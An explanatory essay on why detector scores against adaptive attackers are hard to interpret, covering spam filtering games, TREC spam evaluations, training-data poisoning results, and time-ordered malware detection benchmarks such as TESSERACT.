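# Measuring AI progress against opponents who improve too: spam, fraud, malware and synthetic media

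## What changes when the opponent improves too

Spam filters, payment-fraud detectors, malware detectors and synthetic media detectors all decide whether an item is malicious or fake. The item may be an email, a card payment, a program, or, in the case of synthetic media, an image, recording, video or text that a machine may have made or altered. Attackers, who produce the items a detector should catch, notice what gets through and change what they send. They can use much the same machine-learning methods as the people who build detectors. A detector can therefore get better every year while the share of bad items it stops stays level or drops.

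| Field | Who attacks, and for what | Who runs the detector, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filtering | Bulk advertisers, and phishers after passwords or money | Mail providers and employers, who want usable inboxes and no stolen accounts |
| Payment fraud | Thieves with stolen card details; scammers who talk people into paying them | Banks, card companies and shops, which want fewer losses without refusing honest customers |
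| Malware | Authors of programs that steal data, lock files for ransom or take over devices | Antivirus companies and app stores, whose business depends on safe software |
| Synthetic media | Makers of faked voices, faces or documents, for fraud or propaganda | Social platforms, newsrooms and identity checkers, which need to know what is genuine |

Synthetic media fits the pattern less neatly than spam, fraud and malware. The company behind an image generator wants realistic pictures and may not want to deceive anyone, but its progress still makes detection harder. Researchers who test detectors on new generators in effect treat the company as the attacker, and the term includes such companies here.

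Attackers and defenders both use the same advances in AI. About half of spam is now machine-written, according to *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), an analysis by the email security company Barracuda. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Google's Gemini models caught over 99% of the advertisements that broke the company's rules in 2025 before anyone saw them. Google also cut wrongful suspensions of advertisers by 80% that year, which a catch rate does not measure.

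### Why a level score is hard to read

Researchers can test whether AI systems have become better at mathematics or translation by giving each new system the same fixed set of test items, called a static benchmark. The main problem with this method is that test items leak into training data. But the items do not get harder when a system solves them, so if scores rise from 40% to 80% and nothing leaked, the systems improved.

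A spam filter's catch rate depends on both the filter and the spam, and the spam changes partly because of the filter. In 2017 Google put Gmail's accuracy against spam and phishing at over 99.9%, according to ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*. Kumaran (2022), a Gmail product manager, gave more than 99.9% for spam, phishing and malware together, and Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) gives the same figure for phishing and malware. Over those eight years, spammers started using language models and Google added them to the filter. The 2017 filter would very probably stop a smaller share of today's mail, but only running it on that mail could show how much smaller. When both sides improve and the measured rate stays about the same, people often call it the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to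 run to stay where she is.

The Gmail figure is also coarse. "More than 99.9%" is a minimum, so it covers a filter that lets through 90 of every 100,000 bad messages as well as one that lets through ten. It is unclear, too, which messages the figure counts. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, credits a new language model with blocking 20% more spam than before. A filter that already stops 99.9% of spam can gain only another tenth of a percentage point, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of messages. The 20% may describe one component of the filter, or the 99.9% may exclude much of what users would call spam, but Google's short statements do not give enough detail to tell.

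Independent testers supply a better-defined number. In *VBSpam email security comparative review*, Răileanu and Luca (2026) tested eleven products for the testing organisation Virus Bulletin, using mail streams from the third quarter of 2026. Bitdefender's product caught 99.994% of the spam and 99.970% of the phishing, and blocked no legitimate mail. This is a contemporary score, meaning a detector's score against attackers of its own date. It is good evidence of how the product performed that quarter, but comparing it with a contemporary score from 2016 would not show whether filters had improved, because the two tests would share no messages.

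### True positives, false alarms and base rates

A filter should be judged by its false alarms as well as its catch rate. Suppose it checks 10,000 messages, of which 100 are bad. It catches 95 of the bad ones, so its true positive rate, the share of bad items caught, is 95%. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 good messages, so its false positive rate, the share of good items wrongly flagged, is 1%. Despite these rates, only 95 of its 194 alarms, or 49%, are right.

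The cause is the base rate, the share of bad items among all items, here 1%. If *b* is the base rate, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = *bT* / (*bT* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

The same filter gives very different results at a different base rate. Google told ITPro's readers in 2017 that 50–70% of the messages reaching Gmail were spam. At 60%, the example filter would raise 5,700 correct alarms and 40 false ones per 10,000 messages, so over 99% of its alarms would be right. Payment fraud is much rarer. The European Banking Authority, or EBA (2025), reporting jointly with the European Central Bank, put fraud at around 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area. That is a share of money, not of transactions, so it is only a rough guide to the base rate. At that rate, about one alarm in 500 would be right.

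Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works through the same arithmetic for systems that watch computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, which makes the base rate 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be right, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then care when the alarm went off. He concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system, and that large differences in the catch rate matter much less.

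Base rates change over time, which can also mislead people about progress. Suppose the attackers in the first example double their output to 200 bad messages in 10,000 and nothing else changes. The filter now raises 190 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so the share of correct alarms rises from 49% to 66%. An operator who watched only that share would see a marked improvement, even though the number of bad messages that reach people has gone from five to ten.

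Researchers often prefer a measure that does not depend on the base rate, such as AUC ("area under the curve"). Most detectors give each item a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which an item counts as bad. A lower threshold catches more bad items but also flags more good ones. AUC combines the results at all possible thresholds. It is the area under a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and it equals the chance that the detector scores a random bad item above a random good one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

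The example filter has a high AUC even though most of its alarms are false. If it gives only a verdict of "bad" or "good" and a coin toss breaks ties, it ranks a random pair of one bad and one good message correctly when it flags the bad message and passes the good one, which happens in 0.95 × 0.99, or 94.05%, of pairs. It gives both messages the same verdict in 5.9% of pairs, and the coin gets half of those right, so the AUC is 0.97. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with an artificial data set that has one bad item to every hundred good ones. The detector's curve looks excellent, but the detector would be impractical for many security uses. AUC is useful for comparing detectors across test sets with different mixtures of good and bad items, but an operator who has to deal with the alarms needs the false positive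 rate at the chosen threshold and an estimate of the base rate.

### Three reasons why a score falls

Drift is any change over time in the items a detector receives, whatever the cause. People usually attribute a drop in a detector's score on newer items to drift, but the term covers at least three processes with different consequences.

The data a detector has to classify can change for reasons unrelated to attackers. Phone makers release new operating systems, programmers adopt new libraries, shops open in new countries, and honest companies start to write their newsletters with chatbots. Arp and colleagues describe the data in security problems as continuously changing "due to new attacks or technologies", and new technologies alone would be enough to make a detector less accurate over time. These changes affect good items as well as bad ones, so false alarms can rise even if attackers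 do nothing.

Attackers also get better general tools, built without any particular detector in mind. *PulseGuard* (2026) reports results for DeepFakesON-Phys, a detector from around 2020 that looks for traces of a heartbeat in the skin of a filmed face. Its developers had reported an AUC of 0.999 on a standard set of face-swap videos, but the same trained detector reached only 0.576 on newer "talking-face" fakes, in which software animates a face so that it appears to speak. Its AUC ranged from 0.716 on one generator to 0.384 on another, and an AUC below 0.5 means that the detector rated fakes as more genuine than real videos more often than not. The makers of those generators presumably wanted lifelike speech and weren't thinking about heartbeat detectors. The comparison is imperfect because talking-face videos are a different kind of fake as well as a newer one, and the test included only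 100 real videos. Still, the size of the fall is not unusual. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), open-source deepfake detectors lost about half their AUC on material that had circulated online.

Finally, attackers react to the detector itself, and the drift this causes is called adaptation. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists three ways it differs from ordinary drift: only the malicious items change, the way they change depends on the detector in use because the attacker learns about it first, and the change is always an attempt to defeat that detector.

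Attackers can learn to evade a detector without inside knowledge of it. Sethi and Kantardzic describe an attacker who submits samples like any other user, notes which ones pass as legitimate, and generates many new variants by blending and slightly altering those. Criminals now sell a similar procedure as a product. Udinmwen (2026), in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, reports on a kit that tests scam emails against spam filters and rewrites the blocked ones until they get through. Barracuda's analysts likewise think that attackers use AI to try out wordings and keep those that get past defences. Some of the phishing that Răileanu and Luca found hardest to block also looks adapted to evade detection. One fake invoice led to a page that collected details of the visitor's browser and time zone before redirecting them, which an automated link scanner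 could easily miss.

If a benchmark's compilers keep collecting items, it will come to include material from new phones and new generators. But items collected before a detector existed cannot include attacks adapted to that detector. Sethi and Kantardzic add that the choice of detector partly determines which attacks follow, so two defenders who start with the same mail but install different filters may face different spam a year later.

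The causes are harder to tell apart in practice than to define. A rise in false alarms points towards ordinary change. If performance falls much more for the deployed detector than for a comparable one that attackers have never encountered, that points towards adaptation, although a trick that evades one detector often evades similar ones. Many figures fit more than one cause. Google's Workspace security whitepaper states that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from day to day. Some of that turnover must be deliberate variation to avoid recognition, and some must be new campaigns. None of it defeated the filter, because the figure covers only blocked documents. Research has tended to study the causes separately. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of more than a decade of Android apps, notes that there is extensive work on drift and on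 deliberate evasion but little on how they interact.

### Three questions for a measurement

Much confusion about progress in these fields comes from using the answer to one question as the answer to another.

A contemporary score measures how well a detector works now, provided that the test items are recent, the tester counts false alarms, and the mix of items resembles what the detector will encounter. The score goes out of date quickly, and it applies only to attackers who still behave as they did during the test.

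To measure whether a detector has improved, the old and new versions must be tested on the same attacks. A static benchmark can do this, which is why people keep using them. The result still depends on which attacks are in the set. A new version may beat the old one on attacks from 2019 but do no better on this year's.

No single detector score can show which side is gaining, because that also depends on how many attacks there are, what they cost to mount and what they earn. In the EBA's figures, the fraud rate was stable in 2024, but total losses rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion in a year. The stable rate suggests that neither side gained, though a rate that rounds to 0.002% could rise by a fifth without changing the rounded figure. Strong customer authentication, the European rule that payers must prove their identity in two independent ways, still worked against the frauds it was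 designed to stop. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the money went to recipients outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require it. Fraudsters moved to deceiving the payer. Customers bore about 85% of the losses on credit transfers in 2024, mainly because scammers had tricked them into making the payment themselves. Identity checks do not stop these transfers, because the real customer is making them.

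## Spam filtering as a game between filter and sender

Suppose a filter scores every message and blocks those that score 5 or more. This year's spam scores are spread evenly from 5 to 15, so the filter catches all of it. The spammers then work out roughly how the filter scores mail and rewrite some messages to score below 5. A message that scores 7 has to lose just over 2 points to get through, and each point removed has a drawback, such as extra time or a weaker sales pitch. Rewriting makes sense only if delivery is worth more than those drawbacks. If delivery is worth a change of up to 3 points, messages that started between 5 and 8 now get through. They make up 30% of the spam, so the catch rate falls from 100% to 70%.

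If language models then halve the cost of rewriting, the income from a delivered message covers a change of up to 6 points. Messages that originally scored between 5 and 11 get through, and the filter catches 40% of the spam. The filter is unchanged and would still score 100% on a test set of the old spam.

Now let the filter improve too. A better version adds 3 points to every spam message and leaves the scores of good mail alone, so spam runs from 8 to 18. With cheap rewriting, messages that started between 8 and 11 get through, and the catch rate is back at 70%. More generally, if *r* is the change that a delivery pays for and *m* is the distance from the threshold to the lowest-scoring spam, then

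catch rate = 1 − (*r* − *m*)/10

as long as *r* lies between *m* and *m* + 10. Better filters raise *m* and cheaper rewriting raises *r*, so the catch rate on its own reveals neither.

### Costs and best responses

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, built a general model of this kind. Let *x* be a message as its sender first drafts it and *y* its true class, spam or good. A spammer sends *A*(*x*), which may be a rewritten version, while good messages go out as drafted. The filter's verdict is therefore *C*(*A*(*x*)). The verdict is worth *u* to the filter's owner and *v* to the spammer, who also pays *W* for the rewriting:

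owner's payoff = average of *u*(*C*(*A*(*x*)), *y*)

spammer's payoff = average of *v*(*C*(*A*(*x*)), *y*) − *W*(*x*, *A*(*x*))

Both lines contain *C*(*A*(*x*)), which is the formal reason why a filter has no catch rate of its own. If *A* changes, the owner's payoff changes even though *C* has not. A static benchmark holds *A* fixed. (The full model also charges the owner for each feature the filter measures, but for email that cost is close to zero.)

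Dalvi and colleagues worked out both sides' moves for naive Bayes, then the usual spam filter. The filter assigns each word a number, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in good mail. It adds up the numbers for a message and marks the message as spam if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer's best response is to find the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and make them if they cost less than a delivery is worth. Otherwise the spammer sends the draft unchanged.

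The filter's reply starts from the message that arrives, *x*′, and asks which spam drafts a spammer would have turned into it:

*P*(*x*′ arrives | spam) = sum of *P*(*x* | spam) over all drafts *x* with *A*(*x*) = *x*′

The probability that a good message looks like *x*′ stays the same, because good senders don't rewrite their messages. So the new filter blocks an innocent-looking message if spammers would have rewritten enough likely drafts into it.

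The experiments used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 good messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to it. A delivery was worth 20 units to the spammer. In two of the three set-ups, each changed word reduced that value by one unit, so the spammer would change up to 20 words. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages were missed when blocking a good message counted as ten times as bad as letting spam through.

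| What the spammer does | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by the filter that allows for rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Sends drafts unchanged | 94 | not reported |
| Adds words, at a fixed price per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, at a price per character | 477 | 94 |
| Swaps words for synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Naive Bayes went from catching 80% of the spam to catching none. When the spammer could only add words, the adjusted filter recovered all of the loss. Both results are extreme cases. The simulated spammer knew the weight the filter gave every word, which real spammers don't. The adjusted filter was given the spammer's exact costs, and the spammer wrongly assumed it was facing the original filter. I would expect a smaller drop and a smaller recovery if both sides had less information.

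The same paper also tested ordinary drift by training both filters on Ling-Spam and running them on a different mail collection. The filters did only marginally worse than when trained on that second collection. In this small test, changing the mail collection hurt performance much less than facing a sender who responds to the filter.

Dalvi and colleagues then let both sides adapt over repeated rounds, retraining the filter each time. The filter's payoff kept swinging between two values. The spammer added words that made spam look innocent to the filter, so the retrained filter stopped treating them as innocent. The spammer then dropped those words, they began to look innocent again, and the cycle restarted. A single test of the filter would have given a high or low figure depending on the round.

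### A filter that allows for the response in advance

In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) model spam filtering as a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a move and the other, the follower, sees it before choosing. The filter's designer leads by fixing the filter, and the senders follow by changing their mail in response. The designer therefore picks the filter that will do best after the senders' best response. This fits spam well, since a spammer can test messages against a filter that is already running. An earlier model by the same researchers had both sides move at once, and its guarantees fail if the spammer can probe the filter first.

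In the opening example, a designer who commits first can lower the threshold from 5 to 2 if a delivery earns the spammer enough to cover a 3-point change in score. No spam draft can then get under the threshold profitably, so the catch rate returns to 100%. But the filter now blocks good mail that scores between 2 and 5. If good mail were spread evenly from −15 to 5, that would be 15% of it, and halving the cost of rewriting would force the threshold down to −1 and raise the loss to 30%. Real good mail mostly scores further below the threshold, so the losses would be smaller, but the owner would still have to block more of it to hold the catch rate steady as rewriting got cheaper.

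In Brückner and Scheffer's model, senders incur a penalty for changing a message from its original form, and a parameter ρ controls the size of that penalty. In the simplest version of the game, the best filter is a standard classifier with uneven margins. It has to place spam further from the boundary than good mail, and the extra distance grows as ρ falls. In the version with the best results, the average spam message underwent 1.7 word additions and deletions at the largest penalty they tried and 32 at the smallest. Good messages changed by at most three words, because their senders and the filter's operator mostly want the same thing. These figures are the model's predictions, not counts from real spammers.

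Tests on four mail collections compared game-based filters with ordinary ones. The filters were trained on small samples from the 4,000 oldest messages and tested on the rest, which were split by date into 20 successive blocks. On the three collections that spanned almost three years or longer, the game-based filters did better than the ordinary ones. On the fourth, which covered only a few months, most methods performed about equally. Over all four collections, the best game-based filter significantly beat a standard support vector machine (a common type of classifier) in 69 of the 80 comparisons and lost in six.

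The game-based filters took much longer to train, and their advantage shrank as the training samples grew. The date-ordered test measures only how well a filter handles several years of drift, because the senders of this mail had never encountered Brückner and Scheffer's filters.

### Testing filters on a stream of mail

Researchers were already criticizing spam tests as unrealistic before game-theoretic models of filtering appeared. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett (2003) argued that most studies treated spam as a fixed set of texts to sort, which left out much of the problem. One omission was that the proportion of mail that is spam changes. It ranged from 16.6% to 88.2% across research collections, and from 32% to 90% within a month in one person's mail, so the best filter might change from week to week. Fawcett calculated that, if blocking a good message is ten times as bad as missing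 a spam message, that monthly swing covers nearly half of all the conditions under which one might compare filters.

The content of spam also changed over time. In April 2003 a flood of spam advertised playing cards that showed Iraq's most wanted men, and a few weeks later the words specific to those ads were of little use for identifying spam. Some topics were constant, and others, like Christmas, returned every year. Spammers also distorted their text to get past filters. Fawcett wanted researchers to study all of this on mail in date order, partly because spam is easy to share, whereas he knew of no public data set of genuine fraudulent transactions.

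The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is a yearly event, hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where research groups test their systems on shared tasks. It ran a spam track from 2005 to 2007. *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack and Lynam, 2005) describes the procedure. The filter receives messages one at a time in date order. For each one, it returns a verdict and a score for how likely the message is to be spam. It then receives the correct answer, as if from an ideal user, and can learn from it before the next message arrives.

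Realistic mail was hard to get because people don't want to publish their inboxes. The organisers used both private mailboxes, on which they ran the filters themselves, and a public collection. The public collection contained about 43,000 messages that US regulators had released while investigating the energy company Enron, and about 50,000 spam messages from 2005. The organisers altered the spam to look as if Enron's staff had received it in 2001 and 2002.

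The labels also contained errors. One volunteer had reported his filter's mistakes as he went along, but 421 spam messages were still labelled "good". If the organisers had not corrected those errors, the best filters' false positive rates would have looked more than ten times too high.

TREC reported the share of spam missed and the share of good mail blocked, and summarised them in two ways. One was AUC, subtracted from 1 so that it measured error like the other figures. The other was the logistic average misclassification, or LAM, which converts each error rate *e* to odds, *e*/(1 − *e*), takes the geometric mean of the two odds, and converts the result back into a rate. If a filter blocks 0.23% of good mail and misses 0.95% of spam, its LAM is 0.47%.

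The two summaries can rank different filters first. In *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006), the filter with those error rates had the best AUC, with an error of 0.02%. Andrej Bratko of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia built it using data compression, which few people had expected to work so well for spam. The open-source filter Bogofilter had an AUC error of 0.05% but a better LAM, 0.30%. It blocked only 0.01% of good mail but missed 10.47% of the spam. The organisers tested 53 filters on 318,482 messages, and Cormack noted that the popular open-source ones did neither as well nor as badly as earlier reports had claimed.

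The ideal user was the least realistic part of the design, so in 2006 the organisers added a test in which filters received each correct answer only after about 1,000 further messages. Most filters did worse. On the public English collection, the AUC error of OSBF-Lua, arguably the best filter that year, rose from 0.054% to 0.167%. In 2007 the delay made a larger difference to the share of spam missed. In NIST's *ijs* results, one of the Slovenian filters missed 98 of 50,199 spam messages (0.20%) with immediate answers and 1,535 (3.06%) with delayed answers, while its false alarms barely changed. Some of that filter's success against new spam evidently came from prompt correction.

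*TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2007) also describes a test in which some users never gave filters feedback, and another in which a filter could request only a limited amount. *Overview of TREC 2007* (Voorhees, 2007) reports that late and partial feedback both made filters worse, though long delays seemed to do no more harm than short ones.

TREC also gave an early answer to whether filters or spammers were winning. For 2006 the organisers collected new mail from one of the 2005 volunteers, matching the sample's size and share of spam to the earlier one. The volume of spam he received had grown by about 50% since then. Cormack (2007), in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, concluded that the best and median filters had improved, that the new mail was no harder to filter than the old, and that spammers had not defeated content-based filters. Voorhees reports a further improvement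 in 2007, the track's last year.

This is good evidence that filters which keep learning could keep up with the spam of 2005 and 2006. It is weaker evidence about the contest between filters and spammers. The organisers fixed the order and content of the messages before any filter ran, so the spam could not adapt to the filters. Many of the entries were also research prototypes, which spammers presumably had little reason to study.

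The Conference on Email and Anti-Spam (CEAS) added a live test. KDnuggets' *CEAS 2008 Spam Filtering Challenge* (2008) invited entrants to filter a live stream of email sent through the normal mail protocols, alongside private collections run with TREC's software. The measures were again LAM and AUC. Live mail removes the delay between collecting messages and testing on them, but its senders are still trying to get past other people's filters. A tester who wants to see how senders adapt to a particular filter needs an opponent who can probe it.

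### Attacks on the training data

A filter that learns from each message, as the TREC filters did, also lets spammers target its training data. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes exploratory attacks, which exploit the mistakes of a trained filter, from causative attacks, which tamper with the data that trains it. The spammers in both game models above make exploratory attacks. They choose what to send after the filter exists, and Dalvi and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody has tampered with the training set. In a causative attack, the attacker also has some influence over *C*.

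The attacker may want to get spam delivered or to get good mail blocked. Blocking good mail can help a spammer because a user who keeps losing real messages may switch the filter off. Barreno and colleagues also mention a business that wants a competitor to miss orders.

Researchers tested attacks that contaminate a filter's training mail on SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, using messages from TREC's 2005 public collection. The training inbox held about 1,000 messages. Without an attack, the filter delivered 97% of good mail and marked 80% of spam as spam, and it labelled most of the remaining spam "unsure". When 1% of the inbox consisted of attack messages that led the filter to associate ordinary words with spam, it delivered only 4.6% of good mail in the worst case. Under two weaker but more practical versions of the attack, it delivered 47% and 66%.

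In all three attacks, the share of spam that the filter caught rose from 80% to between 98% and 100%, even though the filter had become useless. Anyone tracking only the catch rate would have recorded a great improvement.

Barreno and colleagues also tried a defence that trains small filters with and without each new message, and keeps the message out of the training set if it clearly lowers accuracy. This removed every broad attack message. The filter again delivered 95% of good mail, and it caught 87% of spam, more than before the attack. The defence did much less against attacks that aimed to block one particular expected message. When the attacker could guess half of that message's words, the message reached the inbox 5.8% of the time without the defence and 19% with it. Training also took around a hundred times as long, and the researchers warned that the defence might reject useful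 examples of new kinds of spam.

A static benchmark with a fixed training set can't detect any of this. A test that gives the filter feedback can, but only if someone adds hostile messages to the stream. TREC's main test assumed that all the feedback the filter received was correct.

### Spam written by language models

Barracuda estimates that about half of spam is now machine-written. Dalvi and colleagues' model assigns a separate cost *W* to changing each feature of a message, and language models have mainly lowered the cost of changing the words. The paper's synonym experiment comes closest to this, though its simulated spammer of 2004 could only replace one word at a time with an entry from a synonym dictionary. Even so, the adjusted filter recovered least in this experiment, with 164 misses against 93 or 94 in the other two. A language model can reword a whole message and keep its meaning,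 which gives a spammer far more options.

The scam-writing kit that Udinmwen described goes further by automating the sender's best response. It requires only feedback on whether a message got through, whereas Dalvi and colleagues had to give their spammer the filter's internal numbers.

Even so, the best commercial filters still work well. In Răileanu and Luca's 2026 test, Bitdefender's product stopped almost all spam, although much of it was probably machine-written. The opening example, in which cheaper rewriting cut the catch rate from 70% to 40%, is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect on bulk mail. One likely reason the filters held up is that they also check things that language models don't make much cheaper to change, such as the sending server's history or the site a link leads to. Another is that filters now use language models too, as Gmail's does, which raises *m*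 while the spammers raise *r*. We can't separate these explanations using the catch rate alone. Testing a filter from before language models on the 2026 mail would help, as would field data on what real spammers pay for rewriting.

Phishing is a harder case for the filter. In the model, doubling the value of a delivery has the same effect as halving the cost of rewriting, since either doubles the change that the sender can afford. A stolen company password can be worth far more than one more reader of an advertisement, so phishers could afford careful rewriting even when people had to do it by hand. In the 2026 test, Bitdefender's product missed about 30 in every 100,000 phishing messages and about 6 in every 100,000 spam messages. This fits the model, though other differences between phishing and spam could also explain the gap. If the model is right, cheap rewriting should make the most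 difference to scams that were once not worth tailoring, such as those aimed at small firms and private individuals. A test on bulk mail streams probably contains too few of these to show the effect.

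## Malware detection tested in time order

The TREC organisers gave spam filters their mail in date order, but malware researchers have often shuffled together several years of good and malicious programs, trained a detector on most of them and tested it on the rest. They usually use ten-fold cross-validation, in which they split the shuffled data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test.

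Splitting a malware collection at random lets the detector train on programs newer than some of those it is tested on. Malware comes in families, groups of closely related programs that behave alike. Suppose a family first appears in 2016 and has 100 members in the collection. A random nine-to-one split puts about 90 of them in the training data, so the other ten or so are easy to recognise. A detector trained and deployed at the end of 2014 would have to recognise all 100 without having seen any of them.

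Papers on malware usually report an F1 score, which combines recall (another name for the true positive rate) with precision, the share of alarms that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and lies closer to the lower of precision and recall. Unlike AUC, it depends on the base rate. A detector that catches 95% of bad items and wrongly flags 1% of good ones has an F1 of 0.65 if 1% of all items are bad, and 0.97 if 60% are.

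### Three rules for a realistic test

Published F1 scores for Android malware detectors had reached 0.99, so Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) asked in *TESSERACT* whether the problem was solved. They re-tested three published detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, training on the first year and testing on the other two. Drebin draws a straight boundary between good and malicious apps, using features it can read without running the app, such as requested permissions. MaMaDroid uses data on which system functions call which others. The third is a neural network that uses the same inputs as Drebin.

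The apps came from AndroZoo, a research archive at the University of Luxembourg, and their labels came from VirusTotal, which scans files with about 70 antivirus products. An app counted as malware if at least four products flagged it and as benign if none did. The researchers excluded apps flagged by one to three products, about 13% of the archive.

Their test had to satisfy three rules:

1. Every training app is older than every test app.
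2. In each test month, the good apps and the malware both date from that month.
3. The share of malware in the test matches the share in real app markets.

Earlier researchers had proposed the first rule, but the other two were new. Without the second, a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones. If all the malware in the data predates a certain Android function, for example, any app in the data that uses the function must be harmless. For the third rule, estimates of the real share of malware ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the researchers chose 10%. The table shows F1 scores with 10% malware in both training and testing.

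| Test design | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Apps of all dates shuffled together | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Detector tested on apps from the past | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Good apps and malware from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three rules satisfied | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The neural network did about as well as Drebin on shuffled data. Under the three rules it scored 0.64, the highest of the three detectors, although MaMaDroid had the best published scores.

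MaMaDroid's published score of 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in training and testing, the decay over time almost disappeared. MaMaDroid scored 0.97 on shuffled data and 0.96 in time order, and Drebin scored 0.98 and 0.94. A program that flagged every app as malware would score 0.95 on such a test, so these scores mean very little. A time-ordered test also needs a realistic proportion of malware.

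### Area under time

To compare detectors that age at different speeds, Pendlebury and colleagues summarise a series of monthly scores in one number, the area under time, or AUT. If *f*(*k*) is the score in test month *k* and there are *N* months, then

AUT = [1/(*N* − 1)] × sum of [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)]/2, for *k* from 1 to *N* − 1

AUT is the mean of the average scores for each pair of neighbouring months. A detector with monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 has pair averages of 0.85, 0.65 and 0.5, so its AUT is 2.0/3, or 0.67. A detector with a perfect F1 score every month would have an AUT of 1.

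A second detector that scored 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7 would also have an AUT of 0.67. The first is better for someone who can retrain every two months, and the second for someone who can't retrain. AUT doesn't distinguish them, and it also depends on how long the test runs.

The 2018 finding that the neural network was the most robust of the three detectors was correct for a two-year test but didn't hold for a longer one. In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested Drebin and the network on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, again training on 2014. On shuffled data, Drebin scored 0.85 and the network 0.84. Over the first two test years the network had the higher AUT, 0.64 against 0.61, but over all four years Drebin had 0.50 and the network 0.49. Year by year, Drebin's AUT was 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39, and the network's was 0.69, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.37.

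### What updating recovers, and what it costs

An operator can slow the decay by retraining the detector each month on the newest apps, but someone has to label them first. Active learning reduces that work by choosing which apps to label. Pendlebury and colleagues chose those the detector was least certain about, because labeling them helps most in deciding where the boundary should lie. Another option is rejection, in which the detector leaves uncertain cases unclassified and quarantines them until a person can look at them. The table shows the results over 24 months.

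| Remedy | Apps to label | Apps in quarantine | Drebin's AUT | MaMaDroid's AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Active learning, 1% of apps | 709 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Active learning, 10% of apps | 7,189 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Monthly retraining on all apps | 71,988 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Rejection | 0 | 10,283 (Drebin), 3,595 (MaMaDroid) | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The first few hundred labels help far more than later ones. For Drebin, 709 labels recovered more than half as much performance as 71,988 did. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day. At that rate, 709 labels would take nine working days spread over the two-year test, 7,189 would take 90, and all 71,988 would take 900, which is longer than the test itself.

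Rejection, which sets aside apps the detector is uncertain about, needs no labels, but someone has to inspect those apps. For Drebin, it did about as well as labelling 1% of the apps, but left more than 14 times as many to inspect. For MaMaDroid, it made results slightly worse. Rejection can't help much when a detector confidently classifies malware as benign.

Operators can also change the mix of good and malicious apps in the training data, which requires no new labels. Training MaMaDroid on equal numbers of each raised its AUT from 0.32 to 0.53, but it also raised the number of false alarms over the two years from 274 to 4,160.

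In Kan and colleagues' four-year test, retraining every month on all the data so far raised Drebin's score to 0.79 and the neural network's to 0.82, not far below their scores on shuffled data. This suggests that the malware of 2018 was different from that of 2014 but not much harder to recognise for a detector trained on recent examples.

Some researchers have tried to avoid all manual labelling by letting the detector label new files itself. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) compared this with active learning on 1.5 million Windows files from 2017 and 2018. They trained a detector on the first month's files and set its false positive rate at 1%.

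- Without any retraining, it had an average F1 of 0.66.
- With every new file labelled, it reached 0.91.
- With 10% labelled, the best selection method reached 0.90, and picking files at random reached 0.87.
- When the detector retrained only on its own confident guesses, F1 fell to 0.61 or lower, because it was learning from its own mistakes.

The detector's guesses did help when combined with real labels for about 1% or 2% of the new files. In a data set of this size, labeling 10% of the new files means labeling about 6,000 a month, or about 78 days' work for the company that can label 80 a day. Even 1% would take it about eight days a month.

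### How fast malware changes

Researchers can measure the speed of drift by tracking changes in the malware or by tracking how much accuracy a fixed detector loses. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) separates the two measures and notes that work on drift needs reliable dates. AndroZoo's dates appear reliable. Pendlebury and colleagues checked 25,000 apps and found that the archive's date always matched the date of the file's first appearance on VirusTotal.

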